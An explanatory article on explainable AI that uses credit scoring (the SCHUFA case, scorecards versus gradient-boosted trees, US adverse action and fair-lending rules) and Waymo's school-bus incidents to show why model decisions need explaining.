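# Machine learning in credit scoring and self-driving cars, and why these decisions need explaining

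## Why are credit scoring and self-driving cars the usual examples in arguments for explainable AI?

Explainable AI is the study of how people can understand what a machine learning model does and why it produced a particular output. Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019), in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, trace interest in the subject back to the expert systems of the 1970s. Interest faded while researchers concentrated on predictive power, then returned in the 2010s as complex models spread into medicine, criminal justice and finance. People who argue that such models need explaining often use the same two examples: self-driving cars and credit scoring, in which a model estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan.

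### A refused loan and a stopped school bus

The credit example comes from *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it cited trade secrecy and would not tell her which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplies information and that its clients make the decisions.

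The driving case happened in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). A car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, with no safety operator aboard, approached a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm.

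OQ needs to know which facts about her lowered her score and whether they are true. She might not learn either from a complete technical description of SCHUFA's method. A letter about a single manoeuvre would be much less useful to the students and their parents, who need to know whether the next Waymo car will stay stopped. Waymo's engineers need to know the cause, and NHTSA needs to know how widespread the behaviour is. If the car had hit someone, a court would also need to know who should be held responsible.

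### What the terms mean

A machine learning model is a program that turns inputs into outputs using a rule fitted to data rather than written by hand. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. The model multiplies each input by a number and adds the results, and "learning" means finding the two numbers that make its predictions best match past cases.

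Credit scoring and self-driving cars, the two standard examples, differ in how easily people can understand the quantities their models use. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists several features, or model inputs, that the American scoring company FICO uses, including the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Any borrower can understand these. A model that works from camera images starts with pixels, and a deep neural network (a model with many layers of adjustable numbers) computes its own internal quantities from them. People usually cannot interpret those internal quantities, according to *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2020).

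A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. SCHUFA kept its formula secret from OQ but may have understood it fully. Deep networks are hard to follow because they are complex, and Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right term for them. Engineers can look at every number in the network and know exactly what arithmetic it performs, but they lack a way to connect millions or billions of numbers to concepts that people care about.

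Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. It has no mathematical definition, and the verbal definitions that Carvalho and colleagues collect differ somewhat. One defines it as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, and another as how consistently a person can predict the model's result. Someone who has watched a model for long enough might be able to predict its results without understanding what causes them.

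Some models are simple enough to understand directly. For the rest, researchers use a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation, meaning one generated after the model is built. These explanations can be wrong, and faithfulness is how accurately they reflect the way the model produced its output. Du and colleagues give the example of a refused mortgage where the explanation lists the main reasons as the applicant being single and having only a high school education. These reasons are less believable than a poor credit history, but they could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the model really does penalize applicants for being single. Du and colleagues consider it extremely hard to tell which. An unfaithful explanation is even harder to catch when it gives a sensible reason, because few people question it.

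*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, says that review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing a model that people can understand. This is too harsh on Du and colleagues, who organise their whole article around that distinction. The criticism is fairer when applied to vocabulary, since Du and colleagues, like Carvalho and colleagues, use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably.

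Explaining one decision also differs from explaining a whole model. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use "local" for the reasons behind a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application, and "global" for a model's general patterns. They suggest that a person seeking a justification wants a local explanation, while a person looking for bias wants a global one. Local explanations can vary in length. Carvalho and colleagues note that an applicant may want the two main reasons for a refusal, while a legal dispute may require every factor. In the Atlanta case, NHTSA went almost at once from considering one incident to considering how the cars behaved in general. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

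### How researchers use the two examples

In a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, Rudner and Toner list credit scoring, medical diagnosis, hiring and autonomous driving as areas where models now make consequential decisions with less and less human supervision. They argue that many laws and procedures assume someone can ask why a decision was made, and one of their examples is a bank customer asking about a low credit limit. They also describe driving as one of the problems that computers could not handle until deep networks came along. They end by advising people to use simpler models whenever possible, which a lender can at least consider. Their account of driving implies that simpler models are much less of an option for the part of it that depends on deep networks.

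Du and colleagues open their review in *Communications of the ACM* with a self-driving car that fails to brake for a stopped firetruck. Near the end, they use a mortgage example to discuss what ordinary people want from an explanation. A refused applicant might ask why a neighbour got a mortgage, or how to get one. The answer to the second question is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the decision to change, such as an income of y instead of x. The firetruck example has nobody seeking a different decision, and the questions it raises are why the car did not brake and whether it will happen again.

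In the survey by Carvalho and colleagues, too, the loan applicant wants to know the main causes of the refusal or what to change. Their driving example, taken from the writer Christoph Molnar, is aimed at engineers. An explanation might show that a car's model recognises bicycles mainly by their two wheels, which would prompt someone to ask what happens when side bags cover the wheels. The example shows how an explanation could prevent an accident, but both it and the firetruck example are hypothetical, and neither is a case of an explanation method finding a fault in a real car.

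### The argument from incompleteness

The most influential general argument for explanation, by Doshi-Velez and Kim, uses both examples in a single sentence. Developers train and grade a model against a stated measure, such as how accurately it predicts default. A good score would be enough if the measure captured everything that mattered, but nobody can write down a complete measure of safety or fairness. Engineers cannot list every test that a semi-autonomous car would have to pass, and nobody can list all the confounds (hidden correlations in the data) that might make a credit scoring system discriminatory. Explanation is the fallback because people who can see the model's reasoning can judge it against standards that the measure leaves out.

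Doshi-Velez and Kim call this condition incompleteness and take care to separate it from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain and reason from there. An incomplete specification produces a bias of unknown size. They find it in five settings:

- In science the goal is knowledge, which nobody can fully define in advance.
- Complex tasks raise a safety problem, because no list of possible failures is ever complete.
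- Ethical aims such as a "fair" loan classifier may be too abstract to encode, and protections for known groups do not cover biases that nobody thought of.
- A model may pursue a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment.
- Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

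Credit scoring raises mostly ethical concerns and self-driving cars mostly safety concerns, so using both examples lets an argument for explainable AI address both. Reviewers use explanations to check whether a loan model bases decisions on improper reasons, and to find situations that a driving model's tests left out.

In the same paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim make two exceptions. Explanation is unnecessary where mistakes have no significant consequences, as with the choice of an online advertisement, and where people have studied a problem and validated a system well enough to trust it without an explanation. They put aircraft collision avoidance in the second group. Self-driving cars might one day belong in the second group too, which is the basis for arguing that thorough testing can replace explanation.

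The argument shows that a test score leaves something out, but not that an explanation will reveal what is missing, although people who use the argument sometimes assume it will. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves offer explanation as only one way of making the gaps visible. It can work only if the explanation is faithful to the model and the person reading it recognises the flaw when they see it.

### One word for several aims

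A year earlier, Lipton had similarly argued that people demand interpretability when the objective a model is trained on does not match the real consequences of using it. But Lipton concluded that "interpretability" covers several different aims, and that a claim that a model is interpretable means little until someone specifies which aim they mean.

One aim of interpretability is trust, which can mean different things. If it means confidence that the model performs well, accuracy figures are enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means being comfortable handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. A car that makes mistakes where human drivers also make them is easier to accept than one that drives past a school bus any driver would recognise. Researchers also want interpretability to help them find causes in the world, know whether a model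 will work in conditions unlike its training data, give a human decision-maker useful information, and check that decisions are fair. A method that helps with one of these aims may not help with another.

Lipton then divides the means of making models interpretable into transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency comes in three forms. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and step has its own meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably arrives at a single solution. Simple types of model are not always transparent. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and its weights can be misleading. For example, the link between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes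 old age. Lipton argues that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

Post hoc explanations let developers keep an accurate but opaque model. Lipton warns that a method tuned to satisfy people may learn to produce plausible but misleading explanations. People already do this, as when an admissions office says it chose applicants for "leadership" but its choices actually track race or gender.

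### Four purposes

For credit and driving, these aims come down to four practical purposes, and an explanation can succeed at one and fail at the rest.

One reason to explain a decision is to let a person contest or correct it. Lipton argues that this requires reasons that someone could show to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. An applicant could dispute a reason such as "two missed payments in March", but has nothing to dispute in a score alone. People can also use such reasons to game the model. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more able to repay.

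Institutions and regulators also use explanations to check the model as a whole. A bank wants to minimise defaults but must also avoid discriminating, and even if each of thousands of letters seems reasonable, there could be a pattern of discrimination that is visible only when looking at all the decisions together. In its Atlanta inquiry, NHTSA likewise asked how Waymo had designed its system to comply with school-bus laws and how well the system followed them.

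The third purpose of an explanation is to find the cause of a failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the school-bus behaviour to a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then wrongly determined that they were in the bus's way and moved off. The test of this explanation is whether the fix works, which is in doubt. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix was adequate.

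The last purpose is to assign responsibility, which knowing the cause does not settle. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a January 2026 incident in Austin. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus, and its software sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No" and the car drove on. These facts do not determine how much blame belongs to the worker and how much to the people who designed a system that would proceed on one mistaken answer. OQ faced a similar problem. SCHUFA said the lender made the decision, but the German court that referred her case worried that the lender could not explain the score because only SCHUFA had its details.

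### Where the two examples part

Credit decisions call for an explanation to each applicant. The lender decides each application separately and has time to write to the applicant, who is often best placed to notice a false entry in the file. The lender can't easily find wrongful refusals in its own records, because the people it refuses never get the chance to repay.

A driving model makes decisions continuously, many of them too fast for anyone to read an explanation of each one, and the people it endangers can do little with a reason after the fact. They need evidence before deployment that the cars behave safely and, after a failure, a causal account good enough to prevent the next one. The needs in lending and driving overlap, though. Regulators also need to check how lending models behave across all applicants. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a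 child near a school in Santa Monica, and the child's family may want a reason addressed to them as much as any loan applicant does.

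## How does machine learning decide who gets credit?

A consumer credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay, and software calculates it from that person's records. Credit ratings, by contrast, are letter grades that agencies such as Moody's and S&P give to companies, governments and the bonds they issue. Analysts study the issuer's accounts and prospects, a committee votes on the grade, and the agency publishes its reasons. Machine learning mostly helps with the preparation, for instance by pulling figures out of company filings or flagging a firm whose risk seems to have changed. Researchers have also trained models to predict the grades from published accounts. Because people still decide the grades, the argument about black boxes in credit is mostly about lending to individuals.

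### From credit file to loan offer

Credit bureaus collect records from lenders about each borrower's accounts, balances and payments. A model's developers summarize these records as features. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab drew up in discussion with banks, lists the usual ones: whether the borrower has paid on time, how much of their available credit they are using, how long they have had credit, what kinds they have managed, and how much new credit they have recently applied for.

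The model turns these features into a probability of default, and its developers have to decide what counts as a default. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) count a new account as defaulted if, within 12 months, the borrower falls at least 90 days behind, goes bankrupt or loses the collateral, or the lender writes the debt off.

The lender then compares the probability, or a score derived from it, with a cutoff. In FinRegLab's example, a lender approves everyone who scores 700 or more, refuses everyone below 600, and looks more closely at the people in between. Lenders can also use the score to set the interest rate. A borrower with a score of 760 might get a mortgage at 6%, while one with 660 pays 6.7% to cover the higher expected losses. The score might also determine whether a credit card has a limit of $10,000 or $1,000. Many lenders add fixed rules or human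 review, so some refusals have little to do with the model.

A credit decision often involves two models. A bureau score, such as FICO or VantageScore, comes from a general model that works on the bureau's file, and many lenders buy the same score. Large lenders also build their own underwriting models, which can use the bureau score as one feature among several or ignore it and work from the detailed bureau records. When SCHUFA told OQ that it only supplied information, it was describing the bureau's role. If a lender feeds a traditional bureau score into its own machine learning model, an explanation of either model alone is incomplete.

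### A scorecard, worked through

Lenders have traditionally used scorecards, which add up points for each of an applicant's features. Developers usually fit them with logistic regression, a method that models the logarithm of the odds of repayment as a weighted sum of the features. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) says logistic regression became dominant in the 1990s because its weights are readable, it outputs probabilities and regulators accept it.

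The points are just a convenient scale for the odds. Suppose a lender decides that 600 points should mean odds of 30 to 1, or 30 people who repay for each one who defaults, and that every 20 extra points should double the odds. Each unit of the natural logarithm of the odds is then worth 20 ÷ ln 2 = 28.85 points. The constant is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30 = 501.9, which gives:

score = 501.9 + 28.85 × ln(odds)

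An applicant with odds of 12 to 1 gets 501.9 + 28.85 × 2.485, or about 574 points. The probability of default at those odds is 1 in 13, or 7.7%. An invented scorecard on this scale shows where the 574 points might come from.

| Feature | Possible points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 510 | 510 |
| Late payments in the past two years | none 60, one 25, more 0 | one: 25 |
| Share of card limits in use | under 30% 42, 30–75% 22, over 75% 0 | half: 22 |
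| Age of oldest account | over 10 years 35, 3–10 years 17, under 3 years 0 | six years: 17 |
| Total | | 574 |

If the applicant pays the card balance down to below 30% of the limit, the score rises by 20 points to 594. The odds of repayment double to 24 to 1, and the probability of default falls to 4%. A lender that refuses anyone with a risk above 5% would reject the applicant before the payment and accept them after it. Anyone with the table can do this calculation by hand.

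### What gradient-boosted trees do differently

Gradient-boosted trees are the main machine learning alternative, and XGBoost is a widely used program for building them. The method starts by giving every past borrower the same prediction, based on the average default rate. It compares that prediction with whether each borrower defaulted, then fits a small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) to the errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, calculates the remaining errors, and fits another tree to those. It can repeat this for hundreds of rounds. For a new applicant, the model adds the outputs of all the trees, scaled by the same fraction, to the starting value and converts the total into a probability of default.

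Decision trees are good at capturing interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. FinRegLab gives the example of a recent late payment on a credit card, which may be a much weaker warning if the borrower rarely uses the card, since they may have simply forgotten about it.

Suppose the default rate is 2% among people with no late payment, however often they use the card. Among people with a late payment, suppose it is 3% for those who rarely use the card and 12% for those who use it constantly. On the scale above, a late payment should lower the occasional user's score by about 12 points and the heavy user's by about 55. A simple scorecard deducts the same number of points from everyone for a late payment, so it will deduct too many from the occasional user and too few from the heavy one. A tree can first split people by whether they have had a late payment, and then split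 only those who have by how often they use the card.

Machine learning can also capture curved relationships, according to FinRegLab. For instance, people who use a moderate share of their credit may be safer than both those who hardly use any and those near their limits. A scorecard can handle that by giving the middle band the most points, but interactions are harder for it to capture. Developers can build separate scorecards for different groups, such as people who have been bankrupt and people who have never missed a payment, but they have to find the useful groups largely by hand. FinRegLab says most such models use fewer than a dozen groups, whereas a learning algorithm may explore hundreds of variations.

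This flexibility means the model no longer has a table like the one above. The effect of a late payment depends on the applicant's other features, so working out the reasons for a refusal requires a separate calculation.

### How much accuracy improves

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of credit-scoring models with AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

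In an often-cited 2015 benchmark, Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on several credit datasets. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, methods that combine many models gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) compared five tree-based methods with logistic regression. The three strongest, including XGBoost, consistently beat logistic regression.

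Zhao and Cochran's study is more useful for judging what happens to borrowers, because it simulates approvals as well as measuring accuracy. It began with anonymized records of 750,266 Americans who had opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. Dropping people with poor or missing data, mostly about their bank accounts, left 424,546. Zhao and Cochran built logistic regression and XGBoost models from the same data and tested them on 107,789 borrowers whose accounts opened in months held back for testing. Of these borrowers, 2,468 had defaulted.

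With credit bureau data alone, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.865 and XGBoost 0.883. The gain of about 0.018 is well below the range in the older benchmark. One possible reason is that Zhao and Cochran used a strong logistic regression baseline, which left less room for improvement. They followed industry practice and split the population into five segments with separate scorecards.

They then simulated lenders willing to take different amounts of risk. The 3% cutoff is typical of mainstream banks and the 7% cutoff of expensive subprime lenders.

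| Cutoff for predicted default | Applicants approved, logistic regression | Applicants approved, XGBoost | Defaulters approved, logistic regression | Defaulters approved, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 7% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

At the strict cutoff, XGBoost approved about 250 more people in every 10,000, but a smaller share of the eventual defaulters. At the loose cutoff, it approved hardly any more people but rejected many more of the eventual defaulters. This makes sense because a more accurate model gives fewer people middling risk scores. It identifies more very safe applicants, whom a cautious lender can approve, and more very risky ones, whom a lenient lender can reject.

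A more accurate model can approve fewer people. When Zhao and Cochran gave XGBoost a conventional credit score and bank account data, it approved 79.4% of people at the 7% cutoff, compared with 81.5% for the score alone. The share of defaulters approved also fell, from 31.6% to 27.1%.

At the 3% cutoff, approvals rise by almost 4% in relative terms, which Zhao and Cochran scale up to about two million more credit cards and 152,000 more mortgages a year. I would treat these as rough upper figures, because they assume that lenders had all been using the older method and that the extra people had no other way to borrow. Everyone in the sample had obtained credit from someone, since the data leave out people whom every lender refused. The test months were also interleaved with the training months, which tends to make a model look more accurate than a test on later data would. Two large lenders,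 JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, supported the research.

### Who gains

Some groups can lose out even when borrowers gain on average. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage data in *Predictably Unequal?* to compare default predictions from traditional and machine learning models. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. When they modelled how lenders would set interest rates in response, differences in rates grew both between and within groups.

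They considered two explanations. A flexible model might infer a borrower's race from other features, even when its developers had left race out. Or it might be better at finding how permitted features, such as income and loan size, relate to default. They attributed the wider gaps mainly to the second. If they are right, a lender could stop its model from inferring race and still see most of the disparity.

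Zhao and Cochran's results look more encouraging. Moving from logistic regression to XGBoost raised AUC from 0.846 to 0.871 for Black and Hispanic borrowers and from 0.870 to 0.885 for white borrowers. The gap in accuracy shrank from about 0.025 to 0.014. Accuracy also improved more for low- and moderate-income borrowers than for richer ones. Approvals rose most consistently for people with recent credit problems, such as missed payments, which suggests that the older models had been grouping together people with quite different prospects.

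The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. Zhao and Cochran's AUC figures show how well a model ranks people within a group. A model can rank Black applicants more accurately and still raise the predicted risk of many of them, and those people will pay more or be refused. The data differ too: one study covers mortgages, and the other covers new credit accounts of many kinds, with race inferred by a bureau. Zhao and Cochran also report conflicting findings from earlier research. In 2024, Blattner and Nelson found little effect on access to credit, while Albanesi and Vamossy found a large increase. A lender therefore has to check whether its own model narrows or widens the gaps.

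### Bank records, rent and other new data

Even a very good model can predict little about an applicant whose credit file is empty. Zhao and Cochran cite official estimates that about 32 million American adults, or 12.5%, had no conventional credit score in 2020 because they had no credit file or too little in it. Lenders hope to judge these people from other records, especially cash-flow data, which show the money moving in and out of their bank accounts.

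Turning a bank statement into features takes a lot of work. Zhao and Cochran built 1,976 of them, including how many days an account had spent below zero, how regular the person's income was and how much of it went to paying debts. They removed transfers between a person's own accounts, which would otherwise have looked like income. Machine learning is often used at this stage, before any model estimates risk. The company that supplied their bank data used its own models to sort transactions into 64 categories, such as salary or rent. A mistake in that sorting could make a person's income look unsteady, and an explanation of the underwriting model would not reveal the mistake.

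Adding bank data helped little for people who already had credit histories. XGBoost's AUC rose from 0.883 to 0.885. Bank data alone gave an AUC of 0.799, far below that of a conventional credit score. People with thin files probably stand to gain more, but the sample had too few of them for reliable results: about 2,000 whom the most common models couldn't score, and 3,000 with scores but no more than two accounts. Experian's *Leading The Next Evolution In Credit With Cash Flow Insights* (2025) advertises up to 25% better predictive performance than conventional scores, but that figure is a maximum reported by the company selling the product.

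### Who uses machine learning now

Published accounts conflict on which models lenders use. *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) calls boosted trees "strong defaults" for working credit scoring systems, but it bases this on how well they perform in comparisons, which doesn't show that lenders use them. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* says nothing has displaced logistic regression in regulated consumer lending.

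FinRegLab's account, which draws on large banks' experience, falls between these. US financial institutions have used machine learning to detect fraud for decades but have been slower to use it in underwriting. Zhao and Cochran report that adoption has sped up over the last several years, mainly at large banks and financial technology firms. Smaller banks have less money and expertise, and FinRegLab says uncertainty about what regulators expect has held them back. Some lenders begin with a "second look", using machine learning only to reconsider people refused under the traditional model.

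Banks also keep these models fixed between updates. FinRegLab says banks do not widely use models that keep learning while in service, or generative AI such as language models, to make underwriting decisions, because they worry about managing the risks. Researchers are testing more limited roles. *CredWise* (2026) describes a research prototype that combines a default-prediction model with software agents and document retrieval to support a human decision, but the prototype is little evidence of what lenders do.

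### The change in US mortgage scores

The largest recent change in American credit scoring has less to do with machine learning than it might appear. In April 2026, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies it regulates, were moving to two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T (*Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*, 2026). The two companies, which buy mortgages from lenders, had relied on an older FICO score since the late 1990s, according to Milliman's *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics* (2026).

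VantageScore 4.0 has reached lenders faster than FICO 10T. After a pilot with 50 lenders, FHFA opened it to every lender on September 4 (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). By then, lenders had used it in more than 9% of the mortgages Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had securitized since May. In September, 37% of conventional applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore 4.0 (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac plan to take their first FICO 10T loans in December 2027 and to accept the score broadly in September 2028. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, will accept both scores from January 2027.

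Both scores differ from the older one mainly in the data they use. Each follows a borrower's behaviour over 24 months instead of using a snapshot, so it can distinguish someone paying down a balance from someone building one up. Meenan (2026) notes in *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac to Accept New Credit Score Models* that both also count rent and utility payments. VantageScore's developer has said that it used machine learning to build the part of version 4.0 that scores people with dormant files. FICO has said that it uses machine learning in its research but builds its scores as scorecards.

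VantageScore 4.0 can score about 33 million more adults than either FICO model, but much of that difference comes from a looser rule about whom to score. Zhao and Cochran explain that FICO's general models don't score people who have no account older than six months or no activity in the past six months. VantageScore scores almost anyone with something in their credit file.

The choice of credit score can change what a borrower pays. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage, a large lender that favours VantageScore, described customers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that could save them thousands of dollars. Ali Ault, a loan originator for 23 years, told brokers that people with long credit histories, including Ault, can score lower on VantageScore 4.0 than on the older FICO model.

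## Why must lenders give reasons, and what does the law now require?

A US lender that refuses someone credit must tell them why. Congress created this duty in 1976 by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). It had passed the original Act to stop lenders discriminating against women, and the amendments also banned discrimination based on race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance.

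Requiring reasons makes discrimination riskier for the lender. A loan officer can't easily put a prejudice in writing, and an investigator can compare an invented reason with the applicant's file. When a model makes the decision, this pressure falls on the people who choose its features and approve its use, and they may never see the letters that give applicants the reasons.

Applicants can also use the reasons to improve their credit or get a lender's mistakes corrected, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), the main federal regulator of consumer lending.

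### What a refusal letter must contain

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires a lender to give an adverse action notice when it refuses credit, closes an account or worsens its terms, unless the change affects nearly everyone with that kind of account. The lender must either state its reasons or tell the person how to get them. The reasons must be specific, include the "principal reason(s)", and accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored".

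The regulation includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. Lenders may use it, but they must not tick the closest item if it isn't the actual reason. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" rather than the form's broader "insufficient credit references".

These rules do not require lenders to disclose much of what an applicant might want to know. The CFPB points out in an archived blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, that a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, or how it relates to creditworthiness. Suppose a lender refuses the applicant with 574 points on the invented scorecard described earlier. Its letter might list a recent late payment and high card balances, but it would not have to mention that paying down the balances would have reversed the decision.

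The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a separate disclosure when the decision relies at least partly on a credit bureau's report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score, the bureau's name and the "key factors" that lowered the score, normally no more than four, in order of importance. The Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers who use such reports.

Lenders often put both disclosures in one letter, but giving one does not satisfy the requirement to give the other. The key factors explain the bureau's score, while the principal reasons explain the lender's decision. A borrower might have a mediocre score because of a short credit history but be refused mainly because their income is too low for the loan. A letter that gave only the key factors would lead that borrower to work on their credit history instead of the income problem.

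### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's. They filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was higher than his. Hansson accused Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, of handing credit decisions to a "black box". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak also complained and had trouble reaching a human who could correct the problem, according to PaymentsJournal.

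New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021) reports that the department found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or in effect. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. Goldman could identify the factors behind its decisions, which included credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. The regulator called the decisions "explainable", according to Banking Dive.

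So the bank could explain its decisions to an investigator, but its customers had to guess the reasons. They were probably confused partly by the difference between holding a credit account and being an authorized user on a spouse's account. The regulator noted that people who rely on a spouse's accounts may wrongly believe they have the same credit profile as their spouse. A couple who shared all their money could therefore get very different limits and, without another explanation, suspect that sex was the reason.

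The regulator concluded that poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency had undermined trust in the decisions. During the inquiry, Apple and Goldman changed a policy that had made approved customers wait six months before appealing their terms. The legal duty to give reasons would not have settled Hansson's complaint, because a lender does not have to send an approved customer an adverse action notice just because someone else got a higher limit.

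### The CFPB's guidance on complex models

In its blog post on machine learning, the CFPB emphasized the rules' "built-in flexibility", including that lenders may name a factor without explaining its relevance. The agency later added a banner saying that this description is incomplete and that the law does not let lenders use technology for which they cannot give accurate reasons.

In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the CFPB took the position that a lender could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by pointing to the complexity of its model. Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, dealt with how specific the reasons had to be. If a model led a lender to refuse someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted future income. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because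 of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop.

This second example had a precedent in 2008, when the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit limits for behaviour such as using their cards at pawn shops and nightclubs.

The official commentary says lenders need not explain why a factor is relevant, and the CFPB drew opposite conclusions from this in its blog post and its 2023 circular. In the blog post, it treated the rule as useful flexibility for models that rely on unintuitive patterns. In the circular, it argued that the rule made it more important to name the factor precisely, since the applicant would have no other way of working out what happened. The circular's reading is more convincing, because an applicant learns almost nothing from a vague label for a surprising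 factor.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, but ECOA and Regulation B stayed in force. The circulars only interpreted the law and imposed no duties of their own. The rule against ticking the closest item on the form is in Regulation B's appendix, so it still applies. Lenders and applicants lost the worked examples of which reasons the agency considered specific and which it considered vague. A lender that writes "purchasing history" today can more easily argue that this is specific enough.

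The duty to give reasons also depends on enforcement. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that the CFPB had faced a sustained effort to cut its funding, staff and supervisory work. Bank regulators and state attorneys general can also enforce some consumer finance laws, and some of those laws allow private lawsuits.

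### Discrimination that nobody intended

The larger change in 2026 concerned disparate impact, which occurs when a rule disproportionately harms a protected group, even if no one intended it. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to such a group.

Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that ECOA covered disparate impact, meaning that a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it fell more heavily on a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, but the defence failed if a less harmful practice would meet that need equally well.

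On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule reversing this, effective July 21. Regulation B now states that the "effects test" does not apply under ECOA. A neutral feature that stands in for race or another protected characteristic can still break the law, but only if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. According to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, the rule did not change the requirements for adverse action notices (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*).

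In July 2025, the student lender Earnest Operations paid $2.5 million to settle a case brought by the Massachusetts attorney general. According to Better Markets, Earnest's model used the loan default rate of each applicant's college, which penalized graduates of historically Black colleges even when they had strong credit scores. A letter truthfully citing the college's default rate as a reason for refusal would not have shown a graduate how the model affected Black applicants as a group.

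Fuster and colleagues traced racial gaps in mortgages mainly to features that lenders are permitted to use, and these gaps could have arisen without anyone intending them. The new version of Regulation B gives borrowers no basis for challenging unintended gaps like these in credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

Other laws still cover disparate impact. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages and other home loans, does so. Some states, including Massachusetts and New York, also have laws that borrowers can use against other kinds of lender. NCLC expects state courts to give little weight to the CFPB's reading of a federal statute when they interpret state laws.

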